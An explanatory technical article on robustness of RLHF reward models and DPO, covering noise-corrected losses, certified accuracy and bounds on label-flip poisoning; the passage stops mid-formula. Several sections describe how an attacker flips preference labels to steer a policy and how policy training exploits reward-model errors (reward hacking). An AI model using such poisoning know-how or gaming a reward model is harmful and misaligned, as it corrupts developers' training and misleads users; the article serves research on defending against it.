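# Average performance and certified robustness in learned reward models

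## Reward models, clean performance and certificates

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and a response and predicts, as a single number, how well people would like the response. Developers of language-model assistants train reward models on comparisons in which a person sees two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. After training on many thousands of these choices, the model can score responses that nobody has looked at. The scores then guide a second system, the policy, usually a language model. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

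A developer can want a reward model to agree with people as often as possible on ordinary data and to remain reliable when something has interfered with the data or the responses. For some kinds of interference, there are methods with a proof that the damage will stay within a stated limit as long as the interference is below a stated size. These methods usually reduce accuracy on ordinary data somewhat. Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrong score would do and on the source of the problem, since annotator fatigue, deliberate sabotage and a policy that has drifted toward responses the model scores wrongly call for different defences.

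### From comparisons to scores

Most reward models rest on a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. If two responses have the scores r₁ and r₂, the Bradley-Terry model puts the probability that a person prefers the first at

P(first preferred) = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)) = σ(r₁ − r₂)

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) is the logistic function, which maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. Only the gap between the scores matters. Adding ten points to every response to a prompt changes no prediction and, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, prove, it does not change the best policy either. A score of 1.5 means nothing until there is another score to set beside it.

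Training adjusts the model's parameters to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. It does this by minimizing a loss, which for each comparison is −log σ(r_w − r_l), where r_w is the score of the winning response and r_l is the score of the losing one.

Suppose someone asks how long to boil an egg, and the reward model scores a clear answer 1.5 and a rambling one 0.5. The gap is 1, so the predicted chance that a person prefers the clear answer is 73%. If the clear answer is labeled as preferred, the loss is 0.31 and training widens the gap a little. At a gap of 2, the prediction would be 88% and the loss 0.13. If the rambling answer is wrongly labeled as preferred, the loss is 1.31 and training narrows the gap. The slope of the loss is 0.73 for the wrong label and 0.27 for the right one, so a single wrong label on an easy pair like this affects training more than a single right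 one.

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) checked whether the predicted probabilities matched crowdworkers' choices. They sorted held-out pairs by score gap and counted how often crowdworkers had chosen the higher-scoring response. Models trained on helpfulness data followed the formula closely, while models trained on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness data were slightly underconfident. The agreement weakened at high scores, which policy training pushes responses toward.

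### What the scores are for

The main use is training a policy. The policy answers a batch of prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Developers usually subtract a penalty, so that training maximises the average of

r(x, y) − β × KL(policy, reference)

Here x is the prompt and y the response. The KL divergence measures how far the policy's distribution over responses has moved from that of a reference model, normally the same language model before this stage of training. The coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty. Rafailov and colleagues justify the penalty on the grounds that a policy far from the reference produces responses on which there is no reason to trust the reward model.

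The other common use, best-of-N sampling, involves no training. A language model writes N responses, the reward model scores them, and the user receives the one with the highest score. Both uses select for high scores, so both select for responses that the reward model overrates. For example, if four responses score 1.5, 0.5, −0.2 and 2.1, the user receives the fourth, even if its score is a mistake.

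Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method of Rafailov and colleagues, drops the separate reward model and trains the policy on the comparisons themselves. A reward is still there implicitly, and it takes three steps to see why. For any reward r, the best policy under the KL penalty has a known form: it multiplies the reference probability of each response by exp(r/β) and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. Solving that expression for r gives

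r(x, y) = β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + a term that depends only on the prompt

where π is the policy and π_ref the reference. The Bradley-Terry formula needs only the gap between two responses to one prompt, so the awkward last term cancels, and what remains is a loss written entirely in terms of the policy. Take β = 0.1 and a policy that has doubled the probability of the winning response and halved that of the losing one. The implicit reward gap is 0.1 × log 4, or about 0.14, and the predicted preference is 53%. A policy trained with DPO thus has a pair accuracy like any reward model, and bad comparisons reach it by a shorter route.

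### Clean performance

Clean performance is average performance when nobody has tampered with the training data or the inputs. It is usually measured by pair accuracy, the share of held-out comparisons that the reward model orders as people did. Guessing scores 50%. Some benchmarks are harder. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) mostly uses one correct response and three wrong ones, so guessing scores 25%. The best model in that paper's comparison averaged 84.1%, which included 98.4% on telling relevant answers from off-topic ones and 66.3% on checking precise instructions such as "answer without the letter u".

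Benchmark accuracy is also an imperfect guide to what developers care about, the quality of the final responses. Malik and colleagues found that their benchmark scores tracked best-of-N results well. The scores predicted policy training results less well, because a high-scoring reward model could do badly there if it was built on a different family of language models from the policy. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports a weaker relationship for reward models meant to fit individual users. The best of the three benchmarks it compares produced a ranking of reward models that correlated at 0.26 with their ranking in best-of-N sampling and at 0.37 with their ranking after policy training, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

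An average can also hide confident errors. Bai and colleagues' preference models (their term for reward models) reached 86% accuracy on a set of comparisons about helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. The worst failure was on a prompt asking how American presidential elections work. One response was an admission of ignorance, and the other was fluent but gave the wrong number of electors. The models strongly favoured the fluent one. A few such pairs barely change the accuracy, but a policy that learns to write such answers can repeatedly earn high scores.

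### Threats, budgets and guarantees

Any claim about robustness needs a threat model, a statement of who or what may interfere, what they can change, how much of it, and what they know. In *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, Ghitu and Wicker (2026) assume an attacker who can change the features and labels of training examples in any way, and who knows the model's architecture, the dataset, the order of training and all the settings. The attacker is limited only by the attack budget, the largest amount of interference that the threat model allows, which here is the number of examples they can alter.

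A certificate is a computed bound that holds for every attack within the budget, under stated assumptions. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019), which certifies the predictions of image classifiers by averaging over random noise, defines certified accuracy as the fraction of test cases that a model gets right with a prediction that provably cannot change within a given distance of the input. For a reward model, each test case is a pair, and it counts as correct if the model orders the pair as people did and a certificate shows that no attack within the budget can reverse the order.

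People use the word "robust" for three kinds of claim, and it pays to keep them apart.

One kind of certificate applies to a particular trained system. Ghitu and Wicker split the preference data collected by Bai and colleagues into 20 parts, trained a copy of a small language model on each part with DPO, and had the copies vote on every token (a word or piece of a word). From the votes they calculated, for each prompt, how many training examples an attacker would have to change before the first token of the answer could differ. With OLMo-1B and the simplest of their voting schemes, the first token was guaranteed to stay the same on 94.6% of prompts if one example was changed, and on 45.5% if nine were. These percentages apply only to those copies, that dataset and those prompts, so a developer with other data has to redo the calculation and may get worse results.

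A theorem about an algorithm applies more broadly but requires more assumptions. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, study a version of DPO that deletes the K comparisons whose reversal could disturb training most. For any attack that flips at most K labels, they bound the distance between the resulting policy and the one ordinary DPO would have learned from clean labels. The proof requires a log-linear policy, which computes its probabilities from fixed features with adjustable weights, and requires training to stay within a bounded region around its starting point. A language model with all its layers trainable does not meet the log-linear condition. The bound on each training step has one term for the bias from deleting comparisons, which can occur even without an attacker, and another for the effect of the flips that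 remain.

Empirical robustness is measured by running particular attacks on a model and recording its performance. Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023) point out in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* that accuracy under the best available attack is only an upper bound on worst-case accuracy, since someone may later find a better attack. Certified accuracy is a lower bound, so the true figure lies between the two, and the gap can be wide.

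Ghitu and Wicker also tested a published attack that manipulated 10% of the preference data. In their worst case for OLMo-1B, the attack's success rate was 48.9% against a single model and 5.7% against the vote of 20. This result is encouraging but not certified, because the certificates cover changes to at most nine examples, far less than a tenth of the dataset. The word "certified" can also refer to a different kind of guarantee. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026) compute a "certified" radius for each response during policy training. This radius covers changes to the weights of the reward model's last layer, not flipped labels or rewritten responses.

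### A stable answer can be a wrong answer

Most certificates guarantee that an output will not change, whether or not the output is good. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, give the example of a classifier that returns the same class for every input. All of its predictions can be certified, but the classifier is useless. A comparable reward model would ignore its training data and always give the longer response the higher score. It would be perfectly stable against attacks that flip training labels, but wrong whenever the shorter response was better.

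Certified accuracy avoids this problem by counting only correct cases, which requires knowing the correct answers. These are available for a test set but not when the reward model scores new responses, so a certificate attached to a new score shows only that the score is stable.

Ghitu and Wicker's certificates still have some value because they do not assume clean training data. If an attacker has already changed five examples and the output is stable against five changes, the clean data would have produced the same output, including any faults. Ghitu and Wicker also certify what they call validity, meaning that no attack within the budget can cause a particular harmful output. Validity allows harmless rewording, so it is closer to what most users want, but someone has to specify the harmful output in advance.

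### Two invented reward models

Suppose a developer is choosing between two reward models. Model A orders 80% of held-out pairs as people did but has no robustness guarantee. Model B orders 75% as people did, and on 60% of all held-out pairs it is both correct and certified to stay correct against attacks within some budget, such as 50 flipped training labels. Choosing the robust model B therefore means giving up five percentage points of clean performance, which is performance when no attack occurs.

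| Situation | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 80% | 75% |
| Worst attack within the budget | Between 0% and 80% | Between 60% and 75% |
| Attack larger than the budget | No guarantee | No guarantee |

The middle row leaves open whether A does worse than B under attack. A might lose two points to the worst possible set of 50 flips and stay ahead, or it might collapse, and the table doesn't show which. If the developer tests A against the strongest known attack and measures 68%, the upper end of A's range drops to 68% and the lower end stays at zero. B's uncertainty is limited to the 15 pairs in every hundred that it orders correctly without a certificate. Some of these may be safe, because many certification methods, as Mangal and colleagues explain, can fail to find a proof where no successful attack exists.

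The 60% is the share of pairs on which B's output is both correct and stable. If it were the share on which the output is stable, right or wrong, the guaranteed accuracy would be only 35%, because that is the smallest possible overlap between the 75% of pairs that are correct and the 60% that are stable. A reader needs to know which meaning "certified on 60% of pairs" has before comparing the figure with anything. Calculating how likely an attack has to be before B becomes the better choice also requires an estimate of A's accuracy under attack, which the developer does not have.

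Real pairs of models show the same pattern on a smaller scale, though the evidence comes from measurements rather than proofs. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) compared a reward model trained in the standard way with one trained using an extra term that rewards similar scores for paraphrases. On ordinary chat comparisons, the standard model scored 93.6% and the other 90.5%. When the researchers altered the wording or format in ways that should not affect which response is better, the scores fell to 78.3% and 82.6%. The model with the extra term therefore scored 3.1 points lower on the original comparisons and 4.3 points higher on the altered ones. The scores after alteration are averages over changes that the researchers designed by hand without targeting a particular model, and they expect attacks tuned to a model to lower its score further.

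Mangal and colleagues doubt that certified robustness must lower clean performance. They argue that a model can in theory be accurate, robust and certifiable at once if inputs with different labels lie far enough apart. That assumption is plausible for images of cats and lorries, but it looks weak for human preferences, because many comparisons are between two responses of nearly equal merit, on which annotators disagree. For reward models, it seems safer to expect some loss of clean performance and measure it.

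### Where interference can enter

The training labels are the most obvious place for corruption to enter a reward model. Annotators who are tired or misunderstand a question make roughly random errors. Someone with access to the dataset can also reverse selected labels to steer the policy towards a particular behaviour. Yang and colleagues consider this attack practical because it does not require adding many new comparisons. An attacker with wider access can tamper with whole training examples, writing the prompts and responses as well as the labels.

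Many developers retrain their models repeatedly. Bai and colleagues, for example, updated their preference models and policies about once a week with fresh feedback. Repeated updates let an attacker see what each one does and adjust. An authorised annotator who wants the finished assistant to favour certain answers can also report insincere preferences, and no security system will detect this because the labels arrive in the normal way.

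Responses can also change when they are scored, by accident or design, even if the training data is untouched. Wu and colleagues found that swapping the format in which right and wrong solutions to mathematics problems presented their final answer could lower a reward model's accuracy from above 95% to 73%. A certificate against altered training data does not cover such changes. Ghitu and Wicker list attacks on inputs after training among the threats that their guarantees do not address.

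The last source of interference is policy training itself, which requires no attacker. Training searches for outputs that score highly, and it finds the reward model's errors as well as what the model gets right. Bai and colleagues tested this by splitting their comparisons in half, training a preference model on each half, and training policies against one model while scoring them with the other. The two models' scores agreed up to about 150,000 training samples, after which the model used for training scored the policy higher than the held-out model did. An attack budget is hard to state for this case because nobody sets how many errors the search may find. The nearest substitute is a limit on how far the policy may move from its reference model.

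## Random label errors: correcting the training loss

The mildest threat is an annotator who sometimes clicks the wrong button. In the usual model, each label is reversed with the same probability e, independently of the other labels and regardless of the prompt or responses. In *ROPO*, Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024) cite studies that put the noise in preference data at 20% to 40% for both human annotators and language models, though they count ambiguous comparisons as noise along with mistaken ones.

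### How random flips shrink the margin

Let P be the probability that a person prefers the first of two responses. The recorded label favours the first response if the person preferred it and no flip occurred, or if the person preferred the second and a flip did occur. The probability of this is

P(1 − e) + (1 − P)e = P + (1 − 2P)e

Liang and colleagues prove that the best fit under the ordinary DPO loss gives this probability instead of P. With P = 0.9 and e = 0.2, the learned probability is 0.74, and the Bradley-Terry score gap falls from 2.2 to 1.05. Flips multiply the probability's distance from one half by 1 − 2e. The margin shrinks, but the preferred response still scores higher until e reaches one half, when the labels are completely random.

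Robust methods sometimes have little to gain. Pair accuracy and best-of-N sampling depend only on the order of the scores. With plenty of data and a model that does not memorise individual labels, random flips don't harm either, so a correction doesn't help. Policy training also depends on the size of the gaps between scores, but halving every gap has the same effect as doubling the KL coefficient β, which developers tune anyway. Lowering β can only partly undo the shrinkage caused by flips, because large gaps shrink by a larger fraction than small ones. At a flip rate of e = 0.2, a tiny gap keeps 60% of its size and a gap of 2.2 keeps 48%.

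Correcting the loss can help more when data is scarce. A pair with P = 0.6 has a learned probability of 0.56 at e = 0.2, so a small sample can easily put the wrong response ahead. A large network may also fit individual wrong labels.

Flipped labels should disagree with what the model has learned from other comparisons, so one remedy is to delete the comparisons with the highest loss, but Liang and colleagues show that this is hard with ordinary DPO. For a clean pair and a flipped pair, both with P = 0.6, and a flip rate of 30%, the clean pair is guaranteed to have the lower loss only once the model's probabilities are within four percentage points of their final values, which is hard to achieve partway through training. Their method gives less weight to comparisons that strongly contradict the model, then filters by loss. They report that the win rate fell by at most 4% with 40% artificial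 noise.

### A loss that cancels the flips on average

*Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) introduces robust DPO (rDPO), which keeps every comparison and changes the loss instead. The method needs the flip rate e as an input.

Write L(w, l) for the ordinary loss on a comparison labeled with w as the winner and l as the loser, and L(l, w) for the loss with the label reversed. The aim is a corrected loss C whose average over possible flips equals the ordinary loss on the true label. That gives one equation for each possible true label:

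(1 − e) C(w, l) + e C(l, w) = L(w, l)

(1 − e) C(l, w) + e C(w, l) = L(l, w)

Multiplying the first by 1 − e and the second by e, then subtracting, gives

C(w, l) = [ (1 − e) L(w, l) − e L(l, w) ] / (1 − 2e)

In the boiled-egg example, the clear answer led by one point, and the ordinary loss was 0.31 for the right label and 1.31 for the wrong one. With e = 0.2, the corrected losses are −0.02 and 1.65. The label is wrong one time in five, so the corrected loss averages 0.31. It is called unbiased because this average equals the loss that a clean label would have given. The same formula works for a separate reward model, with its score gaps replacing DPO's implicit ones.

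rDPO corrects the loss without identifying which labels are wrong. It pushes the policy toward the labeled preference harder than ordinary DPO does on every comparison. This push is in the wrong direction on flipped comparisons, but most comparisons are labeled correctly, so the errors cancel on average. Chowdhury and colleagues show that the extra push is e/(1 − 2e), or 0.33 at e = 0.2, on a scale where ordinary DPO's push ranges from 0 to 1. Unlike the ordinary push, the extra push doesn't shrink as the model fits the label. If a pair appears once and the model can fit it in isolation, the corrected loss keeps falling without limit as the gap between the two responses' implicit rewards widens. The proofs avoid this by bounding the model's parameters.

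Label smoothing, an older heuristic, adds the loss for the reversed label, whereas rDPO subtracts it. If the data already contains flipped labels, which shrink the preference margin, smoothing shrinks it further. For example, if 20% of labels are flipped, a true preference probability of 0.9 becomes 0.74, and smoothing at the same rate reduces it to 0.64.

### What the correction costs

For rDPO, Chowdhury and colleagues bound the gap in average reward between the learned policy and the best one. The bound is of order

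1/(1 − 2e) × √(d/n)

where n is the number of comparisons and d the number of policy parameters. It assumes a log-linear policy, Bradley-Terry preferences, a known flip rate and a starting policy whose responses cover the feature space well. For neural policies, the bound on the parameter error has a further term that more data does not remove.

| Flip rate e | Factor on the error bound | Factor on the data needed for the same bound |
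|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.25 | 1.6 |
| 0.3 | 2.5 | 6.25 |
| 0.4 | 5 | 25 |

These factors compare rDPO on noisy labels with ordinary DPO on clean ones. Much of the increase comes from the noisy data and would affect any method, because when flipped labels cut a margin to a fifth of its size, detecting it takes about 25 times as many comparisons. The bound does not show how much rDPO improves on uncorrected DPO when both train on the same noisy labels.

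Chowdhury and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large to continue film reviews in a positive tone and used a sentiment classifier as the true reward. They kept only pairs with a clear difference in sentiment and flipped 40% of the labels. After 1,000 training steps, the average reward was 0.88 for ordinary DPO, 0.83 for label smoothing and 0.99 for rDPO, which matched DPO on clean labels. With separate reward models, the scores were 0.78 for ordinary training and 0.94 for the corrected loss. The conditions favoured rDPO because the researchers set the flip rate themselves and removed the close pairs. Ordinary DPO still reached 0.88 despite the flipped labels, which fits the result that random label errors preserve the order of responses.

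### Guessing the flip rate wrongly

Outside an experiment, nobody knows e. Suppose the true rate is e and the developer enters a guess g. Averaging the corrected loss over the flips that really occur gives

[ (1 − e − g) L(w, l) + (e − g) L(l, w) ] / (1 − 2g)

The reversed comparison keeps a weight of (e − g)/(1 − 2g), which is zero only if the guessed flip rate g equals the true rate e. The learner behaves as if it had applied no correction and the flip rate were equal to this weight.

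If the guessed flip rate g is below the true rate e, the correction removes only part of the noise. With e = 0.2 and g = 0.1, the remaining flip rate is 12.5%, and a true preference of 0.9 becomes 0.80, compared with 0.74 without correction. If g is 0.3 instead, the remaining flip rate comes out at −25%, and the target for the same pair is 1.1, which is not a probability. No finite score gap then minimises the loss for any pair with P above 0.83, so the gap keeps widening until training ends or a limit on the parameters stops it. Any guess below one half preserves the order of a pair in the average loss, but a guess that is too high makes the scores of clear-cut pairs meaningless, so guessing low seems safer.

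By the same calculation, if the labels contain no flips but the developer guesses a flip rate of 0.1, the loss has no finite optimum for pairs with P above 0.9.

Chowdhury and colleagues suggest choosing the rate by cross-validation. They tried 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 on the dialogue data of Bai and colleagues, and 0.1 gave the best accuracy on test comparisons. Cross-validation finds a rate that works, but it doesn't estimate how many labels are wrong. A 74 to 26 split on a pair may reflect honest disagreement, or a 90 to 10 preference with a fifth of the labels reversed.

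### A test at four flip rates

In *CompassDPO*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared several methods on noisy labels, including DPO, rDPO, Dr.DPO and their own method, CompassDPO. They trained Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, on about 27,000 comparisons labeled by which response is safer, after randomly reversing 0%, 10%, 20% or 30% of the labels. Dr.DPO uses a more conservative objective to reduce the influence of high-loss comparisons. CompassDPO caps unusually large losses and partly reverses the loss on a few comparisons that contradict the model.

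The first figure in each cell below is the percentage of cases in which an AI judge found the model's answer safer than the dataset's preferred answer. The second is the percentage of prompts for which a separate safety classifier judged the model's answer unsafe.

| Labels flipped | DPO | rDPO | Dr.DPO | CompassDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 44.2 / 57.1 | 46.5 / 57.8 | 57.4 / 17.0 | 59.9 / 13.0 |
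| 10% | 45.1 / 60.8 | 46.3 / 59.0 | 56.6 / 19.9 | 58.2 / 17.0 |
| 20% | 43.2 / 66.3 | 44.1 / 60.9 | 54.8 / 24.6 | 56.5 / 18.9 |
| 30% | 41.8 / 69.1 | 43.0 / 65.7 | 52.9 / 32.0 | 55.1 / 22.1 |

All four methods degrade gradually as the flip rate rises. Dr.DPO has a much higher win rate than DPO at every flip rate, but its lead is just as large with no added flips, so most of that lead can't come from resistance to them. As the flip rate rose from 0% to 30%, Dr.DPO's win rate fell by 4.5 points, compared with 3.6 for rDPO and 2.4 for DPO.

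However, DPO had few points to lose, because training on clean labels had raised the model's win rate only about four points from 40.2%. At the highest flip rate, DPO kept 40% of its gain, rDPO kept 44%, and Dr.DPO kept 74%. Which method looks most robust depends on whether one counts the points lost or the share of the gain kept.

The evidence on rDPO is weak. DPO's win rate rose slightly when a tenth of the labels were reversed, which suggests that differences of about a point are due to chance. rDPO's lead in win rate was only 0.9 to 2.3 points, though it did produce fewer unsafe answers than DPO at the three higher flip rates. Liu and colleagues ran each competing method with the settings recommended in its original paper, so the flip rate set for rDPO may not have matched the rate in the data.

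With no added label flips, rDPO's win rate on a larger model, Llama-3-8B, was 82.1%, compared with 69.2% for DPO. The original labels may already have contained errors, or rDPO's extra push on every comparison may help in a short training run whether or not the labels are wrong. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

### One error term for each comparison

A single flip rate treats every comparison as equally suspect. R3M, the method in Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, assumes instead that most labels are sound and a few are badly wrong. It gives comparison i its own error term δᵢ, which shifts the predicted probability of the recorded choice to

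σ(r_w − r_l + δᵢ)

A large δᵢ explains a strange label without any change to the scores. So that the model does not explain every label this way, the loss includes a penalty of λ times the size of each δᵢ, which keeps most of them at exactly zero. This makes the error terms sparse. Training alternates between updating the scores and updating the error terms. The second step has a closed form and costs almost nothing:

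δᵢ = max{ log(1/λ − 1) − (r_w − r_l), 0 }

With λ = 0.4, the threshold log(1/λ − 1) is 0.41. The correctly labeled egg comparison has a gap of 1, above the threshold, so its error term is zero and training proceeds as usual. The wrongly labeled one has a gap of −1 and gets an error term of 1.41. Its push on the scores drops from 0.73 to 0.4, because R3M caps the push from any one comparison at λ. R3M needs no estimate of the flip rate, but someone has to choose λ, and a low value also limits the influence of correct labels on close pairs.

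Bukharin and colleagues prove that the squared error of the learned rewards is at most of order (s + m)/n, where s is the number of corrupted comparisons, m the number of separate rewards to learn and n the number of comparisons. If s is no larger than m, corruption does not change the order of the error. The theorem is weaker support for R3M than it appears, because the bound holds equally for ordinary training without the correction. The theorem sets the penalty weight λ to 1/n in a loss that averages over n comparisons. At that value, the penalty on an error term always exceeds the reduction in loss it could bring, so all the error terms are zero and R3M reduces to ordinary training. If errors occur at a fixed rate, s also grows in proportion to n, so the bound stops improving with more data.

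The evidence for R3M comes from experiments. In simulated robot control, Bukharin and colleagues tested three tasks with three kinds of label error at three levels each, and R3M earned a higher return than ordinary training in 26 of the 27 settings. In the harshest tests, they reversed the labels on the pairs with the largest true difference in reward. With a quarter of all pairs reversed, R3M reached 16% to 26% of the return available with the true reward, and ordinary training reached 8% to 21%. Both methods largely failed, although the error rate was lower than the 40% of random flips in the film-review experiment. The tasks differ too much for an exact comparison, but the harm from label errors depends heavily on which labels are wrong.

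For language models, they added the error terms to DPO and trained Llama-2 7B on existing datasets without adding label flips. Claude 3 Sonnet compared the trained models' responses with those of the model before preference training. On dialogue, the win rate rose from 59.9% with standard DPO to 64.1% with the error terms. On summarization, it rose from 57.7% to 62.1%. Each test used 800 prompts, so each win rate has a sampling error of roughly 1.7 points, and the gains are suggestive. The fitted error terms were nonzero for 1.2% of dialogue comparisons and 10.8% of summarization comparisons. These shares depend on λ and are not estimates of how many labels are wrong.

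### When an adversary corrupts a fraction of the data

rDPO works because random flips are predictable on average. Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2024), in *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, give up that assumption. Their attacker inspects the whole dataset and then alters up to a fraction e of the comparisons in any way, including the recorded behaviour as well as the labels. "Offline" means that the learner has only this fixed dataset and cannot collect more.

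Their algorithms first fit a reward to the share 1 − e of comparisons that it fits best. This trimming also helps against deliberately chosen flips. When the data covers the possible behaviours poorly, many rewards fit about equally well, so the algorithms keep a set of plausible rewards and look for a policy that does well under the least favourable one, an approach called pessimism. The policy search also uses methods that tolerate corrupted data.

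The guarantee limits how much reward the learned policy gives up compared with the best policy or a chosen target. How fast the limit grows with e depends on what the data covers before the attack:

| Coverage assumption | Growth of the bound with e | Reduction when e falls from 1% to 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform: the recorded pairs differ in every direction of the feature space | Nearly proportional to e | About 40-fold |
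| Low relative condition number: they differ enough in the directions that matter for the target policy | e^(1/4) | About 3-fold |
| The previous condition, plus a bounded generalized coverage ratio: the data also represents the target policy's average features well | √e | 10-fold |

Uniform coverage is a strong requirement, since an existing policy rarely produces every kind of behaviour. *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier work on related problems showed that growth proportional to e is the best possible, and that methods achieve it only with uniform coverage.

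More data does not remove the part of the loss that depends on e. Mandal and colleagues write most of their bounds as g(e) + c/√N, where N is the number of comparisons. The second term is ordinary sampling error and disappears as N grows. The first term remains because the attacker controls a fixed fraction of the dataset, so a dataset ten times larger contains ten times as many corrupted comparisons. Nika and colleagues find the same separation when several agents learn from preferences at once.

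Suppose people prefer response A to response B 51% of the time. Flipping 20% of the labels at random lowers the recorded share to 50.6%, so a learner with enough comparisons will still find that A is ahead. But an adversary who controls only 2% of the labels can lower the share to 49% by changing choices of A to B. The data then looks the same as accurate data from people who prefer B, so the learner can't identify the true preference even with more comparisons.

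These theorems cover problems in which both the rewards and the effects of actions are linear in known features. Mandal and colleagues tested their approach on a simulated grid world and left fine-tuning language models to future work. The bounds would provide little information at that scale anyway. The √e bound also contains a factor of d^(3/2), where d is the number of features. For a one-step problem with 4,096 features and 1% corruption, this factor times √e is about 26,000 before constants and coverage terms, while rewards in this problem can differ by at most 128.

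## A fixed budget of hostile label flips

The robust DPO paper by Yang and colleagues assumes an attacker who can only reverse labels, and only K of them. Restricting the attacker this way allows sharper results than permitting any change to the comparisons. The attacker chooses the K labels before training starts and may know which defence the developer uses. The developer sees only the dataset after the attack and an upper limit on K, and has no clean comparisons to check the data against. The developer might set this limit to the number of labels supplied by the busiest annotator, or by the largest group that could plausibly collude.

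### What one flip does

In the boiled-egg example, the correctly labeled pair pushed the score gap up with a strength of 0.27, and the wrongly labeled pair pushed it down with a strength of 0.73. At a gap of 2, the strengths are 0.12 and 0.88. The two strengths add up to 1 in both cases because σ(z) + σ(−z) = 1 for every z. Reversing a label therefore changes the push by the same total amount at every stage of training.

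In log-linear DPO, flipping a label changes the gradient of the loss by an exact amount that doesn't depend on θ, the policy's adjustable weights. Each response has a feature vector of length at most 1. Let v be the features of the winning response minus those of the losing one, and let z be the implicit reward gap. The gradient of the loss on this comparison is −β(1 − σ(z))v before the flip and βσ(z)v after it, so the flip adds βv.

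Anyone who holds the dataset can therefore calculate, before training, how far each possible flip would move the gradient. Yang and colleagues call this distance the impact score:

s = β × (length of v)

If two responses have nearly identical features, the score is close to zero and flipping their label has little effect. The score can reach 2β when the features are very different. A flip reverses the direction of v but doesn't change its length, so an attacker who only flips labels cannot change the ranking of pairs by score. Filters that look for comparisons with a high loss lack this protection, because the loss depends on a model already trained on the flipped labels.

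### How many flips an attacker needs

The same rule limits the attacker. Suppose the attacker wants training to end at a particular target policy. Training settles where the gradient is zero, so the flips have to cancel the gradient that the clean data produces at the target. Let L be the length of that gradient after summing over all comparisons. Each flip moves the gradient by at most 2β. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) prove in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* that the attacker therefore needs at least L/(2β) flips. If the attacker accepts a leftover gradient of length ε, and so a policy near the target, the minimum falls to (L − ε)/(2β).

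With β = 1 and L = 100, the attacker needs at least 50 flips. Fifty would be enough only if the dataset held 50 pairs with the maximum score, all pointing in exactly the right direction. A second bound in the attack paper allows for direction. Let B be the highest impact score and c the largest cosine similarity, ignoring sign, between the feature differences of any two pairs. No attack with K flips can succeed if

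(L − ε)² > B²(K + cK(K − 1))

With B = 2, c = 0.1 and no tolerance, this rules out every budget up to 153 flips, about three times the simpler bound's limit of 50. With c = 1, the limit is also 50. Two near-duplicate comparisons are enough to bring c close to 1, so in a large dataset the second bound may be little better than the simpler one.

Both bounds are only lower bounds, and each applies to one target at a time. An attacker who would settle for a smaller shift in the same direction needs fewer flips. Checking whether a given number of flips is enough is NP-hard in general, so no known method does it efficiently for every dataset. In a small test on Stanford Human Preferences, a dataset of comparisons drawn from Reddit, Yang and colleagues moved a policy measurably away from its clean version by flipping 7 of 50 pairs. They had defined the target as the result of flipping 7 chosen pairs,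 so the test shows that reversing 14% of labels can matter, but not that it is enough to reach a target chosen for its harm.

*Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (Kusaka, Saito and colleagues, 2025) studies a reward model that is linear in fixed features. The labels affect such a model only through a weighted sum of feature differences, so different sets of flips can produce exactly the same rewards. For example, if there is one feature and three comparisons have feature differences of 1, 1 and 2, flipping the first two labels has the same effect as flipping the third alone.

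Their lower bound accounts for this redundancy. It takes the label changes, keeps only the part that the features can register, and divides the sum of squares of that part by its largest entry. In the example, the changes are (1, 1, 0) and the part that registers is (1/3, 1/3, 2/3). The sum of squares and the largest entry are both 2/3, so the minimum is one flip. Their upper bound never exceeds the number of flips in the original attack, which is two here. The theory lets the attacker change label probabilities by fractions, so the minimum is only approximate when labels must be flipped whole.

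Redundancy grows with the number of comparisons per feature. Kusaka and colleagues started from an attack that flips 5% of labels to make a language model's responses longer, and looked for equivalent attacks that needed fewer flips. On Bai and colleagues' dataset of 160,800 comparisons, the new attacks needed 20% to 30% fewer flips, or 3.5% to 4% of labels. The reduction was 8% to 13% on a dataset of 73,907 safety comparisons, and there was none on a dataset of 3,820. Part of the reduction on the largest dataset came from weakening the attack. With the model Phi-3.5-mini, the average increase in response length fell from 55% to 27%.

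A defender who counts the flips in a known attack may therefore overestimate how many the attacker needs. Richer features help somewhat. Kusaka and colleagues prove that adding features never lowers the minimum number of flips needed to produce a given target reward, provided the features stay fixed during training. When the whole network trains, they can prove only a much weaker lower bound.

An attacker who adds comparisons instead of flipping labels needs a different minimum number of changes. For DPO with no existing data, *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (2025) gives upper and lower bounds on how many comparisons the attacker must add. Both bounds grow with the squared distance between the reference policy's weights and the target policy's weights. When there is existing data, the number needed grows in proportion to the amount of that data.

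### Removing the pairs that could do most damage

Yang and colleagues' deletion method, Trim-K, removes the K pairs with the highest impact scores without trying to identify which labels the attacker flipped. If the attacker did not flip the labels of the deleted pairs, the developer has thrown away good data, and the most informative part of it by this measure.

Soft-Trim-K keeps every pair but gives the K highest-scoring ones less weight. The pair at rank r receives the weight

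exp(−(K + 1 − r)/τ)

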